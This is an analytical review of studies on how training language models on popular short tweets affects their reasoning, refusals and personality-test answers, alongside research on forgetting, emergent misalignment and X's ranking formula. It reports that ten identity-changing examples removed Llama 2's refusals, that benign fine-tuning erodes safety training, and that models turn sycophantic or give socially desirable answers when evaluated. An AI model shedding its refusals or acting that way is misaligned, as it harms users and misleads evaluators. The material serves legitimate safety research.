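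| RULER | 29.6 | 71.8 | 80.7 | 90.9 |

These figures have a separate baseline of 81.4 on ARC-Easy, 53.2 on ARC-Challenge and 91.3 on RULER. The scores in the table can be compared with one another, but not with the "before" scores in the main results.

The popular-short copy gained 42 points on RULER after tuning on a few thousand general instructions, which don't teach RULER's tasks, so it must have kept much of the underlying skill and lost the habit of following the request. On ARC-Challenge, however, the gap between the two copies grew from 5.2 to 7.1 points after tuning. That 1.9-point increase is too small to support the researchers' view that it is a sign of real cognitive decline, because each gap has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of questions alone.

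The researchers then increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, nearly all of Alpaca. The best result was 17.3 points below the baseline on ARC-Challenge with chain of thought and 9 points below it on RULER. Subtracting these gaps from the main "before" scores gives about 60% on ARC-Challenge and 85 on RULER. Tuning therefore recovered about 14 of the 23 points lost on RULER, but less than 3 of the 20 lost on ARC-Challenge.

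Alpaca is a poor choice for restoring written reasoning. The researchers report that its 50,000 examples contain 4.8 times as many tokens as the popular-short set, which works out to about 117 tokens per example, including the request. That leaves little room for step-by-step reasoning. Training on so many short answers may also teach a model to skip its reasoning, which could be why "no thinking" was already the most common failure before training on the tweets.

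There is also no test of the same remedy on an undamaged model. Training the released Llama on only 5,000 Alpaca examples seems to have lowered its ARC-Challenge score with direct answers by about 6 points. If 50,000 examples would also lower an undamaged model's score, the remedy causes part of the remaining gap.

Further training on the control posts helped less than instruction tuning. Xing and colleagues trained the damaged model on up to 1.2 million tokens of these long, unpopular posts and then repeated the instruction tuning. The same amount of control posts had lowered an undamaged model's chain-of-thought score by 5 points, so this procedure might leave the damaged model 5 points below its original score even if it fully reversed the effect of the popular tweets.

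The researchers conclude that the damage is "deeply internalized" and reflects a lasting drift in the model's representations, the patterns of internal activity that stand for what it has read. They may be right, but they measured test scores, not representations. The same scores could equally come from damage that a better remedy would undo.

### Why new text overwrites old abilities

A model uses the same parameters for every task, so adjusting them to predict tweets also changes how it answers science questions. Its performance on old tasks can then collapse even though it still has the knowledge it needs.

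Zheng, Cai and colleagues demonstrated this with invented people in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). They trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about those facts, and then trained it on facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last training, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the facts were gone, they retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. It got about 96% right, although the retraining included nothing about those people.

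Zheng and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity. The share of harmful requests it resisted dropped from 100% to zero. Training it on ten examples of refusals, far too few to teach refusal from scratch, brought the share back to about 99%.

The test with invented people is harder to repeat for reasoning. A model can't infer facts about one invented person from facts about another, but worked solutions to half of the science questions could teach it how to solve the rest. A researcher would have to measure how many worked solutions it takes to restore the old score. If a hundred were enough, the ability had almost certainly survived, but if it took a hundred thousand, the model might have learned it again.

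Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how facts can drop out of a model's answers without being erased. In their simplified model, each fact has a key k, the pattern that identifies the question:

k = √α·μ + √(1 − α)·e

Here μ is a part that all keys share, e is specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys overlap. Training on new facts then changes the representation h of every old fact at roughly the same rate,

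dh/dt = −α·δ

where δ is the average error signal from the new facts. If the new answers have something in common, δ is large, and all the old representations shift together towards that kind of answer. They remain distinct from one another, but the new answers now outscore the old ones. Meanwhile, smaller changes to individual facts build up slowly and do lasting damage.

To test this in a real model, Palit and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B on new facts until it stopped recalling many old ones. They then removed the largest single direction from the change to each weight matrix, and most of the lost facts came back. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference.

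Popular short tweets could plausibly cause a shared shift of this kind, because nearly all of them end quickly and few contain any reasoning. A general push towards short answers would produce many "no thinking" failures. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) also argues that training for a task mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so a small change there can hide an ability that remains intact. A model that opens with "The answer is" has little chance to reason, even if it is able to. But Palit and colleagues studied only the recall of facts in one pretrained model, so this explanation is still a guess when applied to reasoning.

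### Tokens that the new text never uses

Some forgetting has a more specific location. A model stores an output embedding for each token, a list of numbers w that it compares with its current internal state h. The better the match, the more probable the token. At each training step the gradient for token t is

(p_t − 1)·h if t is the correct next token, and p_t·h if it isn't

where p_t is the probability that the model gave to t. Training moves w against the gradient, so a token that never occurs in the new text becomes slightly less probable at every step and never gets a push in the other direction.

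These pushes are tiny, but Adam, the usual training algorithm, divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so small pushes that always point the same way become full-sized steps. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced 31% to 51% of forgetting to this drift when they trained English-capable models on Korean text. Raising ε, a small constant in Adam's formula, for the output embeddings alone prevents most of the drift. In seven settings, this removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting without reducing what the models learned. Editing the embeddings after training recovered less than 5%.

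The finding may not carry over to English tweets. When Han and colleagues used Alpaca in English, freezing the output embeddings prevented under 3% of the forgetting in two models and about 12% in a third; most of the damage was in the body of the model.

Absent tokens are also unlikely to explain why popular tweets did more harm than unpopular ones. The vocabulary ratios Xing and colleagues report imply about 43,000 distinct tokens in the popular-short set and 40,000 in the long-unpopular set. Absent tokens could still matter if popular tweets rarely use the words that begin a line of reasoning. Counting those words in both sets would quickly check this.

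### Replay and other ways to prevent forgetting

The best-supported way to prevent forgetting is still to mix in old text, which researchers call replay. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, add it to the training objective:

L_total = L_new + λ·L_replay

A larger λ gives the old text more weight. L_replay can be the ordinary next-token loss or the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the new model's. The KL divergence penalises any change in how the model continues old text.

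The old text needn't come from the original training data. Marek and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B Instruct write its own by giving it only the marker that starts a document, and it produced medical abstracts, fairy tales and computer code. They then trained the model on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary training lowered its average score on three general tests, including ARC-Challenge. Adding a KL penalty prevented nearly all of that loss, whether it was applied to the self-written text or to Olmo 3's pretraining text.

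Ordinary next-token training on the Olmo 3 text, however, made forgetting worse than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this text was also new to Llama, so the model had to adapt to two unfamiliar sources at once. The long, unpopular posts may have been a poor remedy for a similar reason. Xing and colleagues also used next-token training, and tweets differ sharply from ordinary web text.

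Replay is limited by a model's storage capacity. In small models trained on English and then Spanish, Marek and colleagues found that a model close to capacity could learn Spanish only by losing English. Lowering the learning rate also reduces forgetting, but training then takes proportionally more steps. With replay, the rate can stay high.

Results for other methods conflict. Zheng and colleagues raised accuracy on old tasks from 11% to 44% by freezing the bottom layers of the model, while the alternatives they tried reached at most 22%. Han and colleagues found that freezing the bottom layers led to more forgetting and less learning with Korean text. Ganguli's *TFGN* (2026) reports almost no forgetting in an 8-billion-parameter Llama with added components, but withholds how the components work, so other researchers can't check the result.

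### Remedies that nobody has tried on popular tweets

Nobody appears to have tested any of these methods on engagement-selected text. The closest evidence comes from Xing and colleagues, who trained models on mixtures of high-quality posts and posts judged junk. When a fifth of the mixture was high-quality, it prevented nearly all the harm, but the high-quality posts were other tweets, not text from the model's earlier training.

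The obvious next step for a damaged model is to train it on worked solutions to problems instead of Alpaca's short answers. Another option is reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, since it rewards reasoning that leads to the right result. Removing the largest shared direction from the weight changes, as Palit and colleagues did, would need no further training and would test whether training on popular tweets hides the ability to reason or erases it.

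A developer will normally have a copy of the model from before the update and can go back to it, so in practice preventing the loss of reasoning matters more than repairing it. The most useful experiment would train a model on popular tweets with a KL penalty on the model's own writing, then measure how well it predicts new tweets and how well it reasons. If the model learned the tweets and kept its ability to reason, developers could use such text without this particular harm.

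## Does such training change a model's values?

All four models in the tweet experiment gave riskier answers to harmful requests after training on popular short tweets than after training on long, unpopular ones. The tweets' length seems to explain this better than their popularity. Llama 3 8B also began to prefer answers that psychologists associate with psychopathy, but the other three models changed far less. Neither test measures values directly.

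The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defined values as goals that guide a person's life across different situations. Values are hard to identify from a text. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 people which of Schwartz's 19 values they saw in posts from X, and the raters often disagreed. For example, everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" saw concern for others in it, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

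To show that training changed a model's values, a researcher would need to find the same change in priorities across many kinds of situations. Xing and colleagues measured how the models answered harmful requests and which options they preferred in multiple-choice questions about everyday dilemmas, which is narrower evidence.

### Harmful requests

The requests came from AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions, and HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the risk of each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the average to a maximum of 100. They don't give the formula, but nearly all their scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests they multiplied the average by 20. If so, a model that refused everything would score 20 rather than 0.

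The scores are average ratings, not the percentage of requests that a model carried out. A model could average 3 by giving half-helpful answers to every request, or by refusing half of the requests and answering the rest in full.

| Llama's further training | AdvBench risk | HH-RLHF risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 57.2 |
| Long-unpopular set | 68.0 | 63.4 |
| C4 web pages | 75.2 | 62.8 |
| Random tweets | 83.1 | 67.8 |
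| Popular-short set | 88.8 | 70.8 |

Training on popular short posts raised Llama's AdvBench score by 27.4 points, compared with 21.7 for random tweets and 13.8 for clean web pages. Choosing popular short posts over random tweets therefore added only 5.7 points.

The quality of the tweets made almost no difference to how readily Llama helped with harmful requests. Its AdvBench score rose to 83.8 after training on tweets that GPT-4o-mini had classified as high-quality, and to 84.4 after training on those it had classified as junk. The high-quality tweets hardly affected the model's reasoning or its skill with long texts, so a model can evidently become much more likely to help with harmful requests without becoming less capable.

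Xing and colleagues also tested length and popularity separately on AdvBench. The table combines those scores with the ones above.

| Length of posts | No reactions | Any number of reactions | More than 500 reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 tokens | 68.0 | 61.2 | — |
| Any length | 64.8 | 83.1 | 71.2 |
| Under 30 tokens | — | 89.8 | 88.8 |

Llama's risk score was 28.6 points higher after training on short posts than on long ones, but only 6.4 points higher after training on popular posts than on posts with no reactions. Both differences have a minus sign in the paper, which wrongly suggests that the risk fell. Training on long posts barely changed the score from its starting value, whether or not the posts were popular. When the posts were short, also requiring them to be popular changed the score by one point.

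The middle row is odd because random tweets did more harm than either popular tweets or tweets with no reactions, although they include both. It seems more likely that AdvBench scores vary a lot between training runs than that posts with a moderate number of reactions are much worse than posts at either extreme. Qwen2.5 7B's scores support this explanation, since they were 61.0 when popular short posts made up 80% of the mixture and 44.4 when they made up all of it. With that much variation, the 6.4-point gap for popularity is weak evidence, but the 28.6-point gap for length is harder to attribute to chance.

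The direction of the effect is the same in every model and on both tests:

| Model | AdvBench, long-unpopular | AdvBench, popular-short | HH-RLHF, long-unpopular | HH-RLHF, popular-short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 68.0 | 88.8 | 63.4 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 71.2 | 88.0 | 65.8 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.2 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 39.0 | 46.4 | 51.0 | 53.8 |

### Why harmless text can weaken refusals

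Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model on benign tasks could undo its safety training. Xing and colleagues cite this work as a reason to expect training on any tweets to reduce refusals somewhat, and to compare the popular-short set with a control.

The same finding casts doubt on the starting score, because the "before" model had already been tuned on Alpaca. Its score of 61.4 (an average rating of about 3.1, if the guess about the formula is right) is high for a chat model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. The Alpaca examples may have removed many of its refusals before the comparison began. An AdvBench score for Llama as Meta released it would settle the point, but Xing and colleagues do not give one.

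Tuning on up to 50,000 Alpaca examples also reversed at most about 10 points of the 27.4-point rise in Llama's AdvBench score, leaving it 17.4 points above the "before" score. A few examples of refusals might have worked much better. Zheng and colleagues needed only ten to restore the refusals that Llama 2 had lost in the experiment described in the previous section. Nobody appears to have tried this after training on tweets.

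### Answers to personality questions

The personality test, TRAIT, covers eight traits. Five are the "Big Five" that psychologists commonly use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The other three are the "Dark Triad": psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people).

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, built the TRAIT personality test from 71 items in two personality questionnaires for people. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 more specific descriptions and placed each one in five situations, making 8,000 questions. In one question about extraversion, someone takes walks to clear their mind, but inviting friends makes the walks sociable instead of peaceful. The choice is between walking alone and continuing to invite people.

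Each question has four options, two typical of a person high in the trait and two typical of a person low in it. The test uses the probability the model gives each option, averaged over two orderings. A model that always picks the high options scores 100, and one that picks at random scores about 50.

These are the psychopathy scores:

| Model | Before | After long-unpopular set | After popular-short set |
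|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

The average gap between the two sets is 11.5 points, but only 3.3 without Llama. The rise from 2.2 to 75.7 occurred in one model, and about half of that rise also occurred after training on long posts that nobody had liked.

Llama's score also changed erratically with the training mixture. It was 39.7, 39.3, 29.4, 74.1 and 75.7 when popular short posts made up 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the mixture. It was 25.8, 27.3, 23.5, 9.3 and 46.1 with the same shares of posts judged junk. Even training on the high-quality tweets alone raised the score more than tenfold.

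Some of the increase may come from losing the effects of chat training. Lee and colleagues found that models without chat training averaged 27.0 on the Dark Triad, compared with 9.3 for models that had it. They also found that an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 7B scored 49.8 points lower on psychopathy than the untuned version. Text that partly undoes this tuning could therefore raise the score even if it contains nothing cruel. That could explain the score of 39.7 after training on the long-unpopular set. It is a less convincing explanation for the score of 75.7, which is well above the level of random choice. Llama must have become more likely to choose the psychopathic options than the others, at least in this format.

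The Qwen3 4B results have a different problem, because the model's scores before training on the tweets were close to what random answers would give, at 55.9 on agreeableness, 53.1 on conscientiousness and 48.0 on Machiavellianism. After training on either set of tweets, its scores resembled those of an ordinary chat model, with about 80 on agreeableness and over 90 on conscientiousness. This version of Qwen3 is designed to write out its reasoning before answering, while TRAIT uses only the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. Its psychopathy score therefore probably fell because it had learned to answer directly, not because the tweets had improved its character.

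Other traits give a slightly broader picture. The table shows each model's score after the popular-short set minus its score after the long-unpopular set.

| Trait | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | +36.0 | +7.8 | +0.8 | +1.3 |
| Narcissism | +25.1 | +10.1 | −0.9 | +7.9 |
| Machiavellianism | +9.3 | −2.3 | −2.3 | +8.1 |
| Agreeableness | −11.0 | −2.3 | −2.7 | −2.6 |

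Narcissism rose in three models and agreeableness fell in all four, though by less than three points in the Qwen models. These changes support a general claim better than Llama's psychopathy score does, but they are much smaller.

Xing and colleagues point out that the popular-short set is angrier and more toxic than the control, which could have influenced the answers. They report no TRAIT scores for C4, for random tweets, or for popularity and length separately. Readers therefore cannot tell which feature of the posts changed Llama's answers, or how much clean text would have changed them.

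### Do personality tests work on language models?

Psychologists judge a test by its reliability and validity. As *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains, a reliable test gives consistent results, and a valid one measures what it is meant to measure. Construct validity is how well the test fits the theory behind it, and ecological validity is how well its results carry over to real settings.

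Early work was fairly optimistic about using personality tests on language models. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) describes giving models two tests 1,250 times, with varied instructions and biographies, to check whether the answers formed a consistent pattern. Later studies found more problems. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which ChatGPT and Llama models got substantially different scores when researchers reworded the prompts or reordered the options. According to *The Personality Trap* (2026), models also shift towards socially desirable answers once they can infer that someone is evaluating them.

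Xing and colleagues defend TRAIT on the grounds that it asks for decisions in concrete situations, not for a self-description that a model could make up. The comparison with SD-3, a standard Dark Triad questionnaire for people, supports them. Lee and colleagues report these averages for eight models:

| Measure | SD-3 | TRAIT, Dark Triad questions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals when answering freely | 45.7% | 3.3% |
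| Answers that change with the prompt template | 54.7% | 28.1% |
| Answers that change with the order of options | 66.5% | 28.2% |
| Answers that change with a paraphrase | 27.3% | 16.8% |

TRAIT does better on every measure. But Xing and colleagues overstate its robustness to changes in the prompt, since a new template changed more than a quarter of the answers. Two psychology professionals correctly identified the high and low options for 97.5% of a sample of 200. This shows that the options express the right traits, but it doesn't show that a model's choices predict its behavior elsewhere.

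Another concern is whether personality tests are valid for small models. *MindShift* (2025) notes that researchers had mostly validated these tests on large models and had questioned their use on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It argues that newer small models can also give valid results with a suitable test. Llama 3 8B, which is in this size range, was one of the eight models on which Lee and colleagues checked TRAIT.

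Two studies from 2026 compared what models report about themselves with what they do. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, scored both on the Big Five, using a scale from 1 to 5, and defined the gap as

G = average of (K − D)²

where K is the score from the model's self-report and D the score from its decisions. For people, G was 0.445, a typical difference of about 0.7 points. For the largest Qwen3 model it was 1.541, or about 1.2 points. A very small Qwen3 model had a gap of only 0.189, but mainly because both of its scores stayed near the middle of the scale. As with Qwen3 4B on TRAIT, middling scores may mean only that the test isn't working.

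Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found that 11 models' answers to Big Five questions, which measure broad traits, had almost no correlation with risk-taking, honesty or sycophancy (agreeing with people regardless of the facts). Answers to questions about a specific behaviour correlated with that behaviour at about 0.40, similar to the figure for people, when the questions and the task were in the same conversation. When they were in separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy but remained for some other tasks. TRAIT's concrete scenarios are closer to these specific questions, but its "psychopathy" score still combines many behaviours.

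In the tweet experiment, Llama's AdvBench score was almost the same for five of the training mixtures, between 88.8 and 90.6, while its TRAIT psychopathy score ranged from 9.3 to 75.7. This rough check suggests that the psychopathy score did not predict how Llama answered harmful requests. It might still predict other behaviour, such as the advice Llama gives about a quarrel, but Xing and colleagues did not test that.

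### Emergent misalignment

One possible explanation for a broad change in behaviour is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained chat models to write insecure code and the models began giving harmful answers to ordinary questions. AdvBench measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, not whether it suggests something harmful to a user who wanted ordinary advice, as an emergently misaligned model may.

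The training data need not look dangerous. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied bad medical advice and insecure code, but also a set of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They found that the effect on a question depended on how close it was to the training data. They measured this as

distance = 1 − cos(h, c)

where h is the model's internal activity on the question before training and c is the average over the training prompts. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmful answers was −0.73, so more distant questions drew less harmful answers.

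The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues trained models on the same content written either as advice or as computer code, and the code version caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. This may be because the advice version was closer in form to the test questions. If so, tweets should cause less emergent misalignment than bad advice does, because a tweet is neither a user's question nor an assistant's answer. But all of the training data in that study consisted of requests and answers, so applying the finding to tweets is a guess.

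The choice of examples could still affect the result. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one 5% subset of the harmful data produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% produced only 20%. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) traced the effect in Llama more to a tone of unwarranted certainty than to medical vocabulary. Popular tweets may well sound more certain than unpopular ones, but nobody seems to have measured this in the two sets.

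Careful pretraining does not reliably prevent emergent misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) pretrained four models on different data, then trained each on three datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. All four became misaligned every time, including those that had behaved best beforehand.

### Persona vectors

Persona vectors offer a way to look for such changes inside a model. Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 and used them to predict how a training text would shift a model's traits. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, calculate the vector for a trait such as "evil" as

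v = h₊ − h₋

where h₊ is the average internal activity when the model writes as an evil character and h₋ the average when it writes as a harmless one. Steering a model along v, as in the 4chan experiment, makes its answers more evil.

In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, these directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and the early versions could still steer the finished chat model. Later training seems to adjust how strongly the model expresses a trait without removing it. Evil and sycophancy decreased mainly when developers trained the model on comparisons between better and worse answers, rather than on example answers.

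That may matter for the tweet experiment, because after training Llama on the tweets, Xing and colleagues trained it only on Alpaca's example answers. If the tweets had weakened the effect of Meta's comparison training, those examples would probably not have restored it. Llama's psychopathic answers could then come from something it had learned in pretraining, which the tweets only made easier to bring out.

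Nobody appears to have tested either emergent misalignment or persona vectors on engagement-selected posts. A first test would need no new training. A researcher could run both sets of tweets through the original Llama and compare the average of

h · v / |v|

which measures how far the activity on each post points towards the trait. If the popular posts pointed further towards "evil", that would support the idea that their content had caused the change. If the two sets scored the same, loss of chat training would become the more likely explanation. Asking the trained models ordinary open-ended questions would show whether they had become misaligned in Betley's sense.

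### Political leaning

The clearest earlier evidence that continued training can change the opinions a model expresses comes from research on political opinions. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit, after removing posts that a classifier had flagged as hateful. They then measured the models' agreement with the 62 statements of the political compass test, which gives a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10.

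Training on left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and training on right-leaning text moved them to the right. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit forums, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most shifts were much smaller. They also depended on the source of the text as well as its politics. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average, and news text changed it by 0.64.

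The researchers chose the Reddit text by the forum's leaning, not by votes. Neither model had gone through chat training, so the results may not apply to models trained to give balanced answers.

Later work has looked at the original training mixture. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found 1.7 to 6.3 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in the training data of three open model families. For eight policy issues, they calculated the stance of the data as

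(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. The correlation with the models' own stances was 0.88, and the link was already present in most models before chat training. Eight issues are not many for a correlation, and it can't show that the data caused the stances. The experiments by Feng and colleagues are better evidence of cause, though on much weaker models.

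Chat training may hide a political leaning without removing it. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), researchers pushed a model's internal activity in a partisan direction. The model wrote partisan text before chat training and balanced text afterwards, although the push shifted its internal activity just as much in both cases. An update that weakened the effects of chat training might therefore bring out opinions the model had learned earlier.

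However, training on political posts doesn't always make a model more extreme. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained repeatedly on generated tweets wrote more politically neutral tweets over time and fewer far-left or far-right ones. Nobody appears to have measured a model's politics before and after training on popular posts. Researchers could do so with the models from the tweet experiment, and the result would depend partly on whether popular posts lean further to one side than other posts on the platform.

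## Which traits does engagement ranking amplify?

Compared with a chronological feed, the engagement ranking on Twitter/X shows people more posts that are angry, partisan or hostile to political opponents, more entertainment, and fewer posts from news outlets. The popular short tweets in the training experiment were also angrier and more negative than the control posts, although very few of them were angry. Findings about feeds apply only loosely to training text, because a feed ranks posts for each reader, while a training filter selects them by everyone's combined reactions.

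### How a recommender audit works

A recommender audit compares what a platform's ranking shows people with what another ordering would show them. Researchers typically take one user at one moment and collect two lists: the posts that the platform ranks highest for that user, and the newest posts from the accounts the user follows. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, an audit of Twitter from 2025, calls this approach "counterfactual feeds". The amplification of a trait T is then

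A(T) = share of T in the ranked feed / share of T in the chronological feed

Because both lists are for the same user, the user's choice of accounts to follow can't by itself explain a difference between them. Angry tweets may get more likes only because people who enjoy them follow angry accounts, but that preference affects the chronological list too.

The chronological list favours accounts that post often, however, so it is not neutral. It also reflects past rankings, since people follow accounts that the platform has recommended to them, and authors may learn to write what the ranking promotes. An audit misses any influence already present in both lists, so it can understate the long-run effect of ranking.

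### How X scores a post

X (2026) describes its current ranking in the documentation for its published code. A neural network based on Grok takes a user's recent activity and predicts how likely that user is to do each of 15 things with a post, such as like it, reply to it, open a photo, or report it. The post's score is

score = Σ w_i · P(action i)

where w_i is the weight of an action. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights.

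X added the working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author traced the August code with the help of AI, counts about sixty predictions and gives these weights, among others:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
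| Reply | 5 |
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Report | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will react in a given way, not a count of past reactions, so a single report doesn't cancel out 468 likes. Reports are rare, so without a large weight they would hardly affect the score.

Suppose that the network makes these (invented) predictions about two posts for the same viewer:

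| | Holiday photo | Provocative claim |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Probability of a reply | 0.5% | 3% |
| Probability of a report | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| Score | 0.073 | 0.123 |

The provocative claim ranks above the photo, although the viewer is less likely to like it and twenty times as likely to report it. The photo would rank higher only if the probability of a report on the claim rose above about 1 in 2,400. The formula has no separate term for angry replies, so predicting that a viewer will argue with a post can raise its score.

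The system then adjusts the scores. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. An author's second post keeps 62.5%, and later ones keep less, down to 25%. The system can also lift one little-seen post from a small account into the feed. These rules limit how far a few authors can dominate a feed, but none of them targets anger or hostility.

The tweets in the training experiment date from 2021 to 2023, so people saw them through an older ranking. Twitter published a version of that code in March 2023. In the formula quoted in CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, a predicted reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes. In the 2026 weights, a reply counts as much as 10 likes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* points out that the older formula also gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback.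 X did not keep the 2023 code up to date, according to Social Media Today, so outsiders can't reconstruct how the weights changed between 2023 and 2026.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified in 2023

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; later published in *PNAS Nexus*) tested the effects of ranking on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the top ten tweets from each participant's ranked feed, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. On average, the two lists had 2.35 tweets in common.

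Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which list each one came from. They judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether each tweet was political and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged the political leaning and any hostility towards the other side. Some people took part up to four times, for a total of 1,730 pairs of feeds.

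| Readers' judgement | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Author at least slightly angry | 18.4% | 26.0% |
| Author at least slightly anxious | 23.2% | 27.9% |
| Author at least slightly sad | 17.0% | 20.8% |
| Author at least slightly happy | 52.4% | 52.7% |
| Political tweets: author at least slightly angry | 52.2% | 62.3% |
| Political tweets: far left or far right | 12.3% | 18.1% |
| Political tweets: hostile to the other side | 36.7% | 44.1% |

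Amplification was therefore about 1.4 for anger. Among political tweets, it was about 1.5 for far-left and far-right positions and 1.2 for hostility. Happiness barely changed. Both feeds had about the same share of political tweets, so the ranking mainly changed which political tweets people saw rather than how many.

The researchers report an anger effect of 0.47 standard deviations. They divided the difference by the spread of users' average scores, and averages over ten or more tweets vary much less than single tweets do. The published distribution of ratings implies an effect of only about 0.2 standard deviations when measured against the spread of individual tweets' scores. Both figures are correct, but the smaller one is more relevant to a developer because a model trains on individual tweets.

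On the researchers' own scale, partisanship and hostility each rose by 0.24 standard deviations. The ranked political tweets also made readers feel worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious after ranked tweets, but also happier. GPT-4's labels gave broadly the same results for the tweets' content, so the findings don't depend only on partisan readers' judgments of their opponents.

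Some of the extra hostility may come from seeing more posts from political opponents. The ranking raised the right-leaning share of political tweets shown to left-leaning users from 8% to 16%. For right-leaning users, the left-leaning share was 21% in both feeds. More than three-quarters of the participants leaned left, so the averages mostly describe their experience.

The ranking amplified some accounts as well as traits of the text. Elon Musk's tweets filled 1,387 places in the ranked lists (about 8%) and 151 in the chronological lists (about 1%). The news site Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. Reuters tweets filled 14 places in the ranked lists, compared with 532 in the chronological lists, probably in part because news agencies post so often.

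### What users said they wanted

People said they wanted to see more tweets like 64.8% of those in their ranked feed, only slightly more than the 62.6% in their chronological feed. For political tweets, the figure was lower in the ranked feed (55.7%) than in the chronological feed (59.8%). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Ranking by predicted reactions therefore makes people use the platform more, but gives them only slightly more of what they say they want overall, and less of it among political tweets.

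Milli and colleagues then simulated a different ranking. They picked the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that person had rated, breaking ties at random. The resulting feed was happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-ranked one.

Partisanship fell mainly because people saw fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility fell because they saw fewer attacks on their own side, but attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People seem to dislike hostility mostly when their own group is the target, so asking them what they want doesn't remove it.

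Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility worked better, because it greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The test had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter's ranking had already selected, so it shows little about what a platform could achieve by choosing from all tweets. But it suggests that a developer who filters training text by what people approve of would still need a separate check for hostility.

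### Politics and the field experiments on X

Several audits have found that ranking on Twitter, now X, favors right-leaning content. Huszár and colleagues reported in 2022, before Musk bought the company, that Twitter's ranked timeline amplified right-leaning political content. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) audited exposure on X during the 2024 US election, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) lists their work among audits documenting that political and low-credibility content is amplified.

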